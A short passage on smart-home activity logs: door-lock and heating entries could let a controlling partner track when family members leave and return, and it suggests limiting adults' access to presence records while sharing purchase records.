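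The log would also create a privacy problem inside the home. Entries for door locks and heating show when each person leaves and returns, so a controlling partner could use them to monitor the rest of the family. Households could let each adult see the purchases but limit access to the records of who was at home.
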